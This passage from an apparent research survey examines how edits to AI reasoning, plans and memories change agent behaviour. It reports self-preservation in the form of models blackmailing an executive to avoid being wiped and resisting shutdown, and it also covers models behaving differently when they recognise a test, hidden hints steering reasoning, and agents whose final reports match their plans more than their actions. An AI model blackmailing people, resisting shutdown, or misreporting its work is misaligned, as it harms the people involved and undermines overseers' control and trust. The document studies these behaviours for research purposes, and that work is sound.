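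Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four resamples. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of that size would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points. Plan-generation sentences, such as a proposal to email Johnson and make clear that the affair will come out, had a larger effect. Inserting self-preservation sentences at various points also barely changed the blackmail rate, but the original traces had all ended in blackmail, so there may have been little room for an increase.

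Motives and plans differ only on the stricter measure, since ordinary counterfactual importance was similar for all the categories. The stricter measure probably overstates the effect of plans. An agent that never writes anything like a plan to threaten Johnson is unlikely to threaten him, so selecting such traces comes close to selecting them by their outcome. The same kind of selection would more likely inflate the effect of self-preservation sentences than hide it, which makes their low values more convincing.

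### A motive can act without its sentence

Macar and colleagues suggest that self-preservation statements are more post-hoc rationalizations than causes of the blackmail. The evidence supports this claim about the statements, but self-preservation could still be a motive for the blackmail, because an agent can state a real motive accurately even if writing it down doesn't affect what it does.

Resampling also leaves the sources of the motive in the input. The system prompt still tells Alex to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals", and the emails announcing the wipe are still there. The model can respond to both without writing that it wants to survive. The same redundancy makes deletion hard to interpret when an error message already contains the line number.

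Other sentences can carry the motive. One of the paper's examples of plan generation is a threat to expose Johnson's affair "unless he cancels the wipe", so removing "My primary goal is survival" still leaves the aim of survival in the plan. The labels don't cleanly separate motives from plans either. The labeling model was instructed to class a plan that emphasizes survival as self-preservation, yet this example counts as plan generation. If the self-preservation group did include some plans, its low average effect is more surprising, but the boundary between the groups is too loose to isolate the motive.

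Research on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test gives another reason to distinguish a model's stated thoughts from what influences its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found limited causal effects when open-weight reasoning models wrote that they were being evaluated. It also describes a separate experiment in which training on synthetic documents about evaluation design made models score safer on safety benchmarks, although the models did not write about being tested. This second experiment shows that information about testing can change behavior without appearing in the reasoning.

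Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding that does not settle whether self-preservation occurs in current models. Elsewhere in the 2025 paper, they say it challenges the hypothesis that self-preservation drives the behavior. The evidence better supports the narrower claim in the abstract of the conference version of *Thought Branches*, that the sentences are not a meaningful driver of blackmail.

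Testing the motive itself requires changing the situation that produces it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* did this in a different scenario, in which researchers had earlier reported that models resisted shutdown. When the prompt stated that complying with the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting. The team concluded that the model had been trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. In the blackmail scenario, a comparable test might keep the affair and the replacement of Alex's work but remove the threat of a wipe.

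### Edits the model could have written itself

Resampling can also insert an idea. Macar and colleagues tried to steer models away from blackmail, and from exposing private information in a related whistleblowing scenario, by adding sentences with doubts, ethical concerns, questions, calls for a pause, or mentions of consequences or alternatives. They produced on-policy sentences by having the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and keeping those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from another model, or came from the same model in a different context.

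The off-policy sentences barely changed the final blackmail and whistleblowing rates, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The pattern was similar whether the researchers inserted the sentences at the five most influential positions in each trace or at random ones.

They also classified what happened in the text immediately around each insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

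| Source of the sentence | No effect, blackmail (%) | No effect, whistleblowing (%) | Plan shift, blackmail (%) | Plan shift, whistleblowing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 11.4 | 7.1 | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 64.7 | 78.5 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 17.8 | 62.0 | 77.8 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 64.2 | 70.5 |

In slides for a 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects of off-policy sentences to error correction. In their account, the model treats the inserted sentence as irrelevant or as something it did not write, and then ignores or overwrites it. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as resampled ones. But off-policy sentences still shifted the plan in over 60% of cases, only a few percentage points less often than resampled ones, so being ignored cannot fully explain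 their weak effect on the final outcome.

Some of the new plans may have been no better than the old ones. In one trace, the agent was considering Johnson's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The agent then considered telling others about the affair so the company would remove Johnson before he could carry out the wipe. This counts as a plan shift, but it moves the agent towards using the private information.

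The resampled sentences may also have differed from the others in content. They can refer to details of the agent's current plan, whereas a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" would fit almost anywhere. Resampling can produce an expression of doubt only where the model sometimes expresses doubt on its own, and its decision may be easier to change at those points. Sentences chosen using the model's own token probabilities still had smaller effects than resampled ones, so probable wording alone does not explain the difference.

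The local results differed on mathematics problems, where handwritten sentences had no effect in only 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled ones. Handwritten sentences also shifted the plan more often, in 64.7% of cases compared with 55.1%. Resampled sentences still had a slightly larger local effect on average, scoring 3.84 out of 5 compared with 3.49. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Off-policy edits therefore don't always understate how much a model depends on its reasoning.

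### Why one sentence was enough in the grid world

The weak effect of handwritten sentences seems to conflict with Okcu and colleagues' finding that a single handwritten sentence often changed an agent's preferred move, even when the agent was almost certain. No experiment in either paper directly explains the difference, so the following explanation is an interpretation.

The grid-world agent had to name a move as soon as the sentence ended. The models in the blackmail scenario kept reasoning and could return to their original plan, much as the models in von Recum and colleagues' tests recovered from inserted mistakes. Requiring an immediate action therefore measures the sentence's effect before any correction, while a full continuation measures the effect that remains afterwards.

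The sentences also differed in whether they recommended an action. The one in the grid world recommended a move that the agent already ranked second, while those in the blackmail scenario mostly raised only a doubt or a question. The closest grid-world counterpart to the blackmail sentences is the neutral control sentence, which rarely changed the agent's preference.

Both differences probably contribute. To separate them, a researcher could insert the same recommendation into the grid-world reasoning and let the agent either act immediately or continue reasoning. If the effect shrank only when the agent continued, correction would explain the smaller effect. The researcher could also insert a specific alternative into the blackmail reasoning, such as "The right response is to send a professional appeal to Kyle", and see whether it worked better than a general expression of doubt.

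### A hint the reasoning never mentions

Macar and colleagues also tested an influence that the model's written reasoning left out. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, with or without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. The model answered each question 100 times in each condition. The researchers selected 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one reasoning trace that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

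They then transplanted these traces into prompts that did not contain the hint. For a trace with sentences S_1 to S_N, they inserted the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and generated 100 continuations from each point. If P_i is the share that reach the hinted answer X after i sentences,

P_i = p(X | question without hint, S_1, …, S_i).

Any increase in P_i must come from the transplanted text, because the hint is gone. This is the same design as a swap between two histories, with the reasoning added one sentence at a time.

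The share usually rose gradually over the trace instead of jumping at one sentence. The model continued from the biased reasoning and often reached the hinted answer, although nothing in its prompt favored that answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the hint slightly affects many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and these effects add up. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint, which suggests that it reconsidered less.

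The gradual rise is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. The researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and almost any trace that argues for an answer makes that answer more likely as more of the trace goes into the prompt. A useful control would transplant traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If their curves rose in the same way, the shape would reflect how these models reason in general. The comparison of "Wait" avoids this problem because it covers all the traces with and without the hint.

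The result also suggests that the reasoning was not purely post-hoc. The hint may have favored an answer from the start, but the text written under its influence could lead the model to that answer without the hint. The written reasoning therefore had a causal effect, even though it didn't mention the hint.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read the same résumé under different names and decided whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. The researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. The effect of a group C is the average change in the probability of an interview after one of its sentences:

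effect(C) = average over S_i in C of [ p(yes | S_1, …, S_i) − p(yes | S_1, …, S_{i−1}) ].

For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the probability by 7.5 percentage points, perhaps because it made clear that the decision was not yet about whom to hire. For another, a sentence noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Sentences with different effects also appeared at different rates for names associated with Black women and with White men. In a regression across eight résumés, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these names, and the result was statistically significant for five résumés. The regression did not use resampling, so it can't rule out that the name influenced the sentences and the decision separately.

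The résumé traces also show that a sentence can strongly predict a decision while having little effect on it. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but resampling showed that the sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision.

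## Changing the plan

Researchers can edit a plan in the same ways as a reasoning trace, but they usually have to look for the effect across a whole run. This is because a plan can come dozens of commands before the actions it describes, whereas a sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" comes immediately before the decision.

### Supplied, self-written and enforced plans

Editing a plan tests different things depending on who wrote the plan and what carries it out. SWE-agent's designers supply the same plan for every task, so changing it tests whether the model follows instructions, not whether plans the model writes itself explain its actions.

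An agent's own plan can match its later actions even if the model never uses the plan, because both depend on the task description. Some systems, such as *Plan-and-Act* (2025), use one model to write the plan and a second to carry it out with some freedom.

A program can also force an agent to follow a plan, whoever wrote it. When it does, a match between the plan and the actions is not evidence that the model would have followed the plan on its own.

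### Eight settings for a repair plan

Liu and colleagues studied a supplied plan by running SWE-agent with four models on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The standard plan has the four phases described earlier: navigation, reproduction, patching and validation.

They compared this plan with seven alternatives. One removed the plan entirely, and two left out either reproduction or validation. Two others added a phase, either running the project's existing tests at the start and end or summarizing the changes before submission. Another moved the patch ahead of the reproduction test. The last kept the standard plan but repeated it every five steps.

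The researchers also used 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, which are harder and less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. The study covers 21,120 runs in total, which is consistent with three runs of the standard plan and one of each alternative for every model and problem.

A program assigned each command to a phase. Reading files counted as navigation, and editing the application's code counted as patching. A new test counted as reproduction if it came before the first edit and as validation if it came after. Two of the researchers labeled 320 commands by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

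### The compliance score

Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and L the set of phases that occur in the run. The score combines three measures:

phase compliance: PPC = |Φ ∩ L| / |Φ|,
order compliance: POC = LIS / |Φ|,
phase fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ L|.

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur at all. For POC, one lists the step at which each planned phase first occurs, in the order of the plan. LIS is the length of the longest increasing sequence in that list, skipping entries where necessary. PPF falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. The overall score is the geometric mean:

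PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

In one run, the agent worked on a reproduction test in steps 1 to 4, first read the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. In the plan's order (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate), the first occurrences are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence is 1, 8, 10, so POC is 3/4. All four phases occurred and there were no others, so PPC and PPF are both 1, and

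PC = (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91.

The run described earlier that went straight from reading to editing and never wrote a test has a PPC and a POC of 1/2 and a PPF of 1. Its score is the cube root of 0.25, about 0.63, even though it skipped half the plan. Neither run fixed its bug.

### Compliance and success

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small, a coding model, nearly always followed the phases in order but added others, especially running existing tests. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often skipped or reordered phases, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. The table gives average compliance scores for six of the altered settings, first for runs that fixed the bug and then for runs that did not.

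| Plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Without validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 |
| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 |
| Summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 |
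| Reordered | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
| Repeated every five steps | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 shows a large gap between successful and failed runs, and the failures probably caused much of it. In several settings, the model often kept writing tool calls in the wrong format until the program ended the run. This happened on 349 problems when the plan left out reproduction and on 413 when it added a summary. These runs ended too early to reach the later phases.

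The next table shows how each change affected the number of bugs the other three models fixed, compared with the standard plan.

| Change to the plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan removed | Small drop | Small drop | Substantial drop |
| Reproduction removed | Notable drop | Notable drop | Drop |
| Validation removed | Large drop | Less than without reproduction | Slight drop |
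| Existing tests added | Small drop | Small drop | Larger drop |
| Summary added | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Reordered | Moderate drop | Moderate drop | From 191 to 196 fixed |
| Repeated every five steps | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |

Overall, an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-V3's five extra repairs with the reordered plan were probably due to chance. On the problems where its result was the same in all three standard runs, it fixed 38.3% with the standard plan and 38% with the reordered one.

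### Agents that follow a plan they never received

Without any plan, most Devstral-small runs still went from navigation to reproduction, patching and validation, with some other steps in between. GPT-5 mini did much the same but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly read the code and edited it, with little testing.

A likely reason is that the standard plan describes ordinary software practice, and several coding agents put a version of it in their prompts. A model trained on successful runs from such agents can learn to go through the same phases whether or not the prompt asks for them.

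High compliance is therefore not evidence of causal dependence. For a given phase, the dependence is

P(phase occurs | plan) − P(phase occurs | no plan),

and compliance measures only something like the first term. Devstral-small complied closely with the standard plan but lost little when the researchers removed it. The DeepSeek models complied less and lost more. The models that looked most obedient thus seem to have needed the plan least.

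The link between compliance and success has the same problem. Successful runs complied significantly more often than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini, failed runs complied slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard problems, which it was more likely to fail, so difficulty could have produced this pattern even if following the plan helped.

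### Which comparisons test the plan's effect

Replacing the standard plan with any of the seven alternatives is an intervention, because the model, the problem and the rest of the program stay the same. Comparing successful with failed runs, one model with another, or SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro is not an intervention on the plan. For example, compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, but its problems differ from those in SWE-bench Verified in many ways.

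The seven changes test different aspects of the plan. Removing the plan also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the agent. Repeating the plan keeps its content the same but puts a copy closer to the agent's next action, so the improvement from reminders suggests that a plan loses influence as the history grows. Reordering keeps the phases and roughly the same length, so it is the cleanest test of content. In every case, the two histories diverge as soon as the agent takes a different action, so the comparison measures the plan's total effect on the run.

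Chance also affects the results. Liu and colleagues found statistically significant differences between identical runs with the standard plan, so they repeated their analysis using only the problems that each model had solved in all of those runs or in none of them (287 to 401 per model). They reached similar conclusions.

The plan's content affects what agents do. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests less consistently with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase than with no plan. Neither prompt asked for such a test, so the three-phase plan must have discouraged a habit the models already had.

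In the reordered setting, Devstral-small kept its habit of writing the reproduction test before the patch, contrary to its instructions, and still scored 0.84 in successful runs. Its average order compliance was 0.75, exactly what an agent gets for following the old order when the plan calls for the new one. The score may also be too low for an agent that follows the new order, because the labeling rules count any new test after an edit as validation. Unless the researchers changed those rules for this setting, such an agent could not have scored 1.

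### Plans the agent declares

Oota and colleagues studied plans that agents write themselves. They tested three openly available models on ALFWorld's household tasks, SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of website tasks, Mind2Web and WebArena, under three conditions. In the first, the agent acted step by step without a plan. In the second, it chose a type of plan and wrote one, which a program added to the same step-by-step agent's input. In the third, the agent chose a type of plan and a program made it work according to that type.

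There were four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. With a sequential plan, the agent can revise the remaining steps after it completes each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. A search plan consists of several candidate plans. The agent carries out each candidate separately, and then a judging model picks the best run.

For the step-by-step agents, a rule-based program matched each plan to the actions that followed. It counted the structure as preserved only if all the steps it could check occurred in order, but it allowed other actions in between. The paper's main result is that agents preserved the structure in 22% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks. The detailed results range more widely, with 12% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified and 42% to 68% on WebArena, which the main result leaves out.

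Agents preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash preserved 36.7% of plans with four or five steps and 21.4% of those with six or seven. A fixed chance of deviating at each step could explain this decline, even if the agent never forgot its plan. With an 80% chance of carrying out each step in order, it would preserve about 37% of plans at an average of 4.5 steps and 23% at 6.5. For Gemma-4-26B, however, the share fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, a much steeper drop than a fixed chance per step would produce.

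The measure is also uncertain. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and each agreed only weakly with the program (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed with each other about as weakly (0.35), so it is often unclear whether a run followed its plan.

### What enforcement changes

The following table shows the share of ALFWorld tasks each model completed.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
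|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.440 | 0.535 | 0.112 |
| Own plan in the input | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.153 |
| Enforced: predefined | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.515 |
| Enforced: sequential | 0.633 | 0.662 | 0.550 |
| Enforced: hierarchical | 0.840 | 0.714 | 0.600 |
| Enforced: search | 0.918 | 0.796 | 0.495 |
| Enforced: type the model chose | 0.721 | 0.667 | 0.560 |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of removing an agent's self-written plan. Having its own plan in the input made little difference to how often an agent succeeded. The results were similar on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly worse with a plan (0.360 compared with 0.384), Qwen3.6-35B did slightly better and Gemma-4-26B did about the same. The plans could still have changed the agents' actions without much effect on their success rates.

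The paper highlights the increase from 0.48 to 0.92 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but enforcement isn't the only difference between the two conditions. The higher figure comes from search, which gives the agent several attempts and a judge to choose between them. When the researchers also allowed the agent with no plan three attempts and used the same judge, search still did better by 0.117 to 0.381, depending on the model, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the type of plan itself, it reached 0.72.

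The predefined plan comes closest to testing enforcement alone, because the program carries out a fixed list. It raised success by about 0.08 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.01 for Qwen3.6-35B, but by 0.36 for Gemma-4-26B. Much of the benefit for the first two models therefore seems to come from revising plans, dividing the work or trying several approaches. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the executor, because the agent wrote a new plan in each condition.

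Enforcement shows that a particular way of organizing the work can help a model succeed, but not that the model's actions depend on the plan it reads. The researchers didn't run their checking program on the enforced runs, because the plan's order was guaranteed by construction. Enforcement also doesn't show that the model plans well. With sequential plans, the agents completed every planned step, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 37% of the tasks. A judging model's ratings of the plans also hardly predicted success, with correlations of at most 0.18 in absolute value. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which checks agents' plans against formal definitions of the tasks, likewise finds little evidence that agent architectures give models planning competence.

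### Removing and corrupting an agent's own plan

The most direct removal test of an agent's own plan measures activations instead of actions. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked Llama-3.1-70B to write a plan before its second action in ALFWorld and recorded the run. They then replayed the same actions and observations without the request for a plan or the plan itself. Just before each action, they compared the model's activations in the two versions:

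contrast = 1 − cos(h_with, h_without),

where h_with and h_without are the activations with and without the plan, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The contrast is 0 when the activations point in the same direction.

Over 80 tasks, the contrast averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. In a small test with Qwen3-32B, it grew over the run instead. Part of the drop may be an artifact, because the replay keeps the thoughts the agent wrote after making its plan, and these can restate the plan in the version meant to lack it. The two versions also differ in length. Mehta and Datta discarded the model's output in the version without the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the agent would have acted differently.

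The researchers also tested what happens when a program deletes old messages to save space. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when the program kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages. When the program also kept the plan, the success rate was 20.7%. The plan evidently could not replace the missing observations and actions, but the researchers no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they could not calculate the uncertainty.

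Most corruption tests target procedures supplied to the agent. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the procedures for a task by removing information, adding irrelevant material or making them false. They also altered the user's request, the information carried over from earlier and the tool descriptions. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and broke down the results by type of change for five of the models. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, changes to the procedures did the most damage, and false procedures did slightly more than any other single change. On the other benchmark, which involves using software applications, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage.

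Xu and colleagues then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had failed after some alteration but succeeded without it. The agent rarely questioned the altered information. This sample excludes every case in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered, so it can't show how often agents resist false instructions. The success rates also don't show whether the actions matched the altered procedure.

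Other researchers change the whole plan by having a different model write it. *PEAR* (2025) combines different planner and executor models, and finds that the choice of planner affects success more than the choice of executor. With Gemini-2.0-flash as the planner, the system scored only about 30%, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini-2.5-flash, while most combinations scored around 65% or more. The executors' results therefore depended on the plans they received. But a weaker planner changes everything about the plan at once, and a low score doesn't show whether the executor failed by following a bad plan or by abandoning it.

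No published experiment seems to have corrupted or swapped a text-based agent's own plan and recorded whether its next actions followed the plan or the observations. Mehta and Datta list shuffled and paraphrased plans among the controls still needed. The plan sentences in the blackmail experiments were part of a reasoning trace, and work on robot policies uses camera images. In that robot setting, *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) reports that plans had more influence after training on scenes that did not reveal the right decision.

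Suppose the bug-fixing agent plans to read two files, and either order is sensible. A researcher could reverse the order in the plan, leave the history unchanged and record which file the agent opens first. In a second condition, the error message would name the file that the plan puts second, to test what the agent does when its plan and its observations favor different actions. Paraphrasing the original plan without changing the order would show how much rewording alone affects the agent's choice.

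### When an agent should depart from its plan

A compliance score counts it as a failure when an agent departs from a bad plan for a good reason. GPT-5 mini, for example, often skipped the reproduction test on easy problems, where the bug report probably contained enough information to find the fault. On harder problems, it followed the plan more closely.

Liu and colleagues also found problems that the agents solved only without a plan: 23 for DeepSeek-V3, 11 for DeepSeek-R1, 28 for Devstral-small and 34 for GPT-5 mini. Excluding problems with unstable results left 4, 7, 16 and 4. In the cases they examined, the agent with the standard plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its patch without success. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The model might have remembered the fix from its training data, so skipping the test may not have been good judgment.

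Enforcing a bad plan can be worse than letting the agent ignore it. In an example from *LLM-BabyBench* (2025), a model wrote all its moves through a grid in advance, and a program carried them out without giving it feedback. One action failed because the cell was occupied. The program repeated that action eight more times, as the plan required, and the agent finished eight cells from its target.

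Some evaluations therefore reward agents for departing from their plans. *When Tools Fail* (2026) counts an agent as recovering when it retries after a temporary fault, finds another route or gives up on a task that has become impossible. But being able to reconsider after every step doesn't guarantee better recovery. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares agents that plan all their tool calls in advance with agents that plan one at a time. When the tools became less reliable, both usually lost similar amounts of accuracy. On one set of questions, however, Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy fell by 0.178 when it planned step by step and by 0.078 when it planned ahead.

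Another solution is to correct the plan instead of departing from it. In Kumar, Guo and colleagues' *Plan-and-Patch* (2026), the executor follows the plan exactly. If the run fails, the executor identifies the faulty steps, the planner rewrites only those, and the executor starts again from the beginning. The written plan remains an accurate record of the steps the system tried to carry out, which it would not if the agent improvised without updating it.

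Agents also depart from good plans. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that received advice mid-run covering all five elements of the known repair, but carried out only part of it and failed. To tell such a lapse from a justified departure, a researcher could keep the plan fixed and vary whether the agent encounters an obstacle that makes the plan unsuitable. An agent with good judgment should follow the plan unless the obstacle is present, while an agent that has lost track of its plan will depart from it in both cases.

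In ordinary use, agents often depart from their plans, and on average this does not seem to be a warning sign. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 2,646 real coding sessions with a stated plan in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. The agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Useful and harmful departures could cancel out in such an average.

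The agents' final reports are a poor way to discover these departures. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the sequence of actions implied by each report with the stated plan and with the log of the agent's actions. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log.

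## Altering stored memories

Unlike a plan, which usually belongs to one task, a memory carries text from one task to the next. When an agent succeeds after receiving a lesson from an earlier attempt, researchers can test whether the lesson contributed by altering it and running the task again. The result can depend on where they make the change, because a program selects which memories the model sees.

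### From storage to action

After a task, the program has a record of the attempt and some feedback, such as whether it succeeded. In the systems that Zhao and colleagues studied, successful attempts can go into the store whole, as raw experience. Condensed lessons can come from failures too. For each new task x, a retrieval step R selects from the store S the few items m that the model will see:

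m = R(x, S).

For example, the ExpeL system converts task descriptions into lists of numbers and retrieves the past attempts whose lists are most similar to the new task's. It retrieves up to two attempts for ALFWorld's household tasks and up to six for questions about Wikipedia articles. ReasoningBank stores only lessons and retrieves three of them, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice.

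Editing the store S may therefore leave m unchanged. Suppose the store holds 200 lessons, the program retrieves three for each task, and a researcher corrupts 20 at random. In about 73% of tasks, none of the three retrieved lessons is corrupted, so the model receives the same input as before. Even if every retrieved corrupted lesson changed the agent's action, the researcher would see a change in only 27% of tasks and might conclude that the agent hardly uses its memory.

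An edit to the store can also change which memories the program retrieves. A corrupted lesson may no longer resemble the task, so the program retrieves another lesson instead. If the agent keeps learning, its altered actions also produce different later memories. To test whether a memory influences an action, a researcher has to change m after retrieval and keep x fixed, as Zhao and colleagues did. Editing the store measures how the whole system performs with damaged records.

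### Edits to raw and condensed experience

Zhao and colleagues tested 13 models in four memory systems. ExpeL collects its experience in advance, while Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory add memories as they work. G-Memory shares its memories among several cooperating agents. The nine task sets covered household chores, online shopping, other website tasks, two kinds of mathematics problems and four kinds of knowledge questions.

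| Edit | Raw experience | Condensed experience |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Leave out the whole section | Leave out the whole section |
| Empty | Keep the heading, delete the attempts | Keep the heading, delete the lessons |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Damage key words |
| Irrelevant | Insert attempts at unrelated tasks | Insert general remarks on another subject |
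| Filler | Not used | Replace the lessons with symbols |

In one example, the raw experience was a successful attempt to find out which of two men died first, with two searches, their results and the answer. The shuffled version began with the message that the answer was correct, followed by the searches. A condensed lesson for the same kind of task was to look up the exact name when search results were ambiguous. The irrelevant version of the lesson was that literature contains various genres and styles.

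In the paper's example of a corrupted lesson, error markers replaced a few words, but the advice to look up the exact name was still readable, so an agent could follow the damaged lesson almost as well as the original. None of the edits gave the agent a clear lesson recommending a different sensible action, which would have tested more directly whether it followed the lesson.

### Strong effects of raw experience, weak effects of lessons

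Removing or altering raw experience lowered success on most tasks, but the edits to lessons usually made little difference. The table shows some results for G-Memory on 134 ALFWorld tasks. G-Memory's raw experience came partly from a prepared collection and partly from the agents' own earlier attempts.

| Model | Edit | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Prepared attempts replaced with irrelevant ones | 78.4 | 47.8 |
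| Qwen3-235B | Agents' own attempts emptied | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with symbols | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Agents' own attempts shuffled | 75.4 | 47.0 |

The Qwen3 system completed 41 fewer tasks when its input contained irrelevant attempts, and one fewer when symbols replaced the lessons. The drop of 41 is strong evidence that the system's actions depended on the raw experience, but it may be larger than the benefit of good experience, because an agent that copies steps from an unrelated task may do worse than an agent with no example.

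The pattern also appeared in other systems. ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 53% of 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, when its lessons were intact, and between 47% and 56% after the various edits. Zhao and colleagues compared six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, each of which had written its own lessons. The larger models succeeded more often but did not depend more on their lessons, and their success was still much more sensitive to raw experience than to lessons.

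In ExpeL, the lessons may be redundant because the model also receives the raw attempts. ReasoningBank rules this out by supplying only the lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of website tasks, which involved a shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum and a map. Corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols had little effect and sometimes raised success slightly.

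### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues first suggest that many lessons are too vague or don't fit the new situation. They looked at website tasks that agents completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three kinds. Some agents drifted from the user's request to a task the lesson suggested, some relied on wrong assumptions about the page, and some drew conclusions before checking. Drifting accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the website, but 19% to 45% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

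One user asked what refund to expect, including shipping, for an order canceled in 2022. The agent with lessons noted that one lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was visible. It reported $2,126.32 without opening them, which counted as a failure. The agent without lessons opened the details of a different order and reported $365.42, which counted as a success. But according to another example in the paper, this second order was placed on May 17, 2023. It can't have been canceled in 2022, so $365.42 was probably the wrong answer.

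These failures are poor evidence that agents ignore their lessons. If the lesson kept the agent from opening the order's details, it influenced the action, and the agent failed because the advice didn't suit the task. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall success, so the agent must have completed more tasks only with lessons than only without them. Some of these reversals may be due to chance variation between runs. But if lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, the average change in success will understate how often they matter.

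The second proposed cause is that models favor recent text over retrieved memories. To test this, the researchers estimated how sensitive the model's output was to each part of the prompt. For practical reasons they used an approximation:

score(s) = (1 / |s|) Σ_{i in s} ‖∂L / ∂e_i‖,

where s is a part of the prompt, |s| is its number of tokens, e_i is the list of numbers that represents token i, and L is the model's prediction loss. A high score means that small changes to these numbers would have a large effect on the loss. On ALFWorld, lessons scored low throughout Qwen3-32B, raw experience had a moderate score, and the record of the current attempt had the highest score in the later layers.

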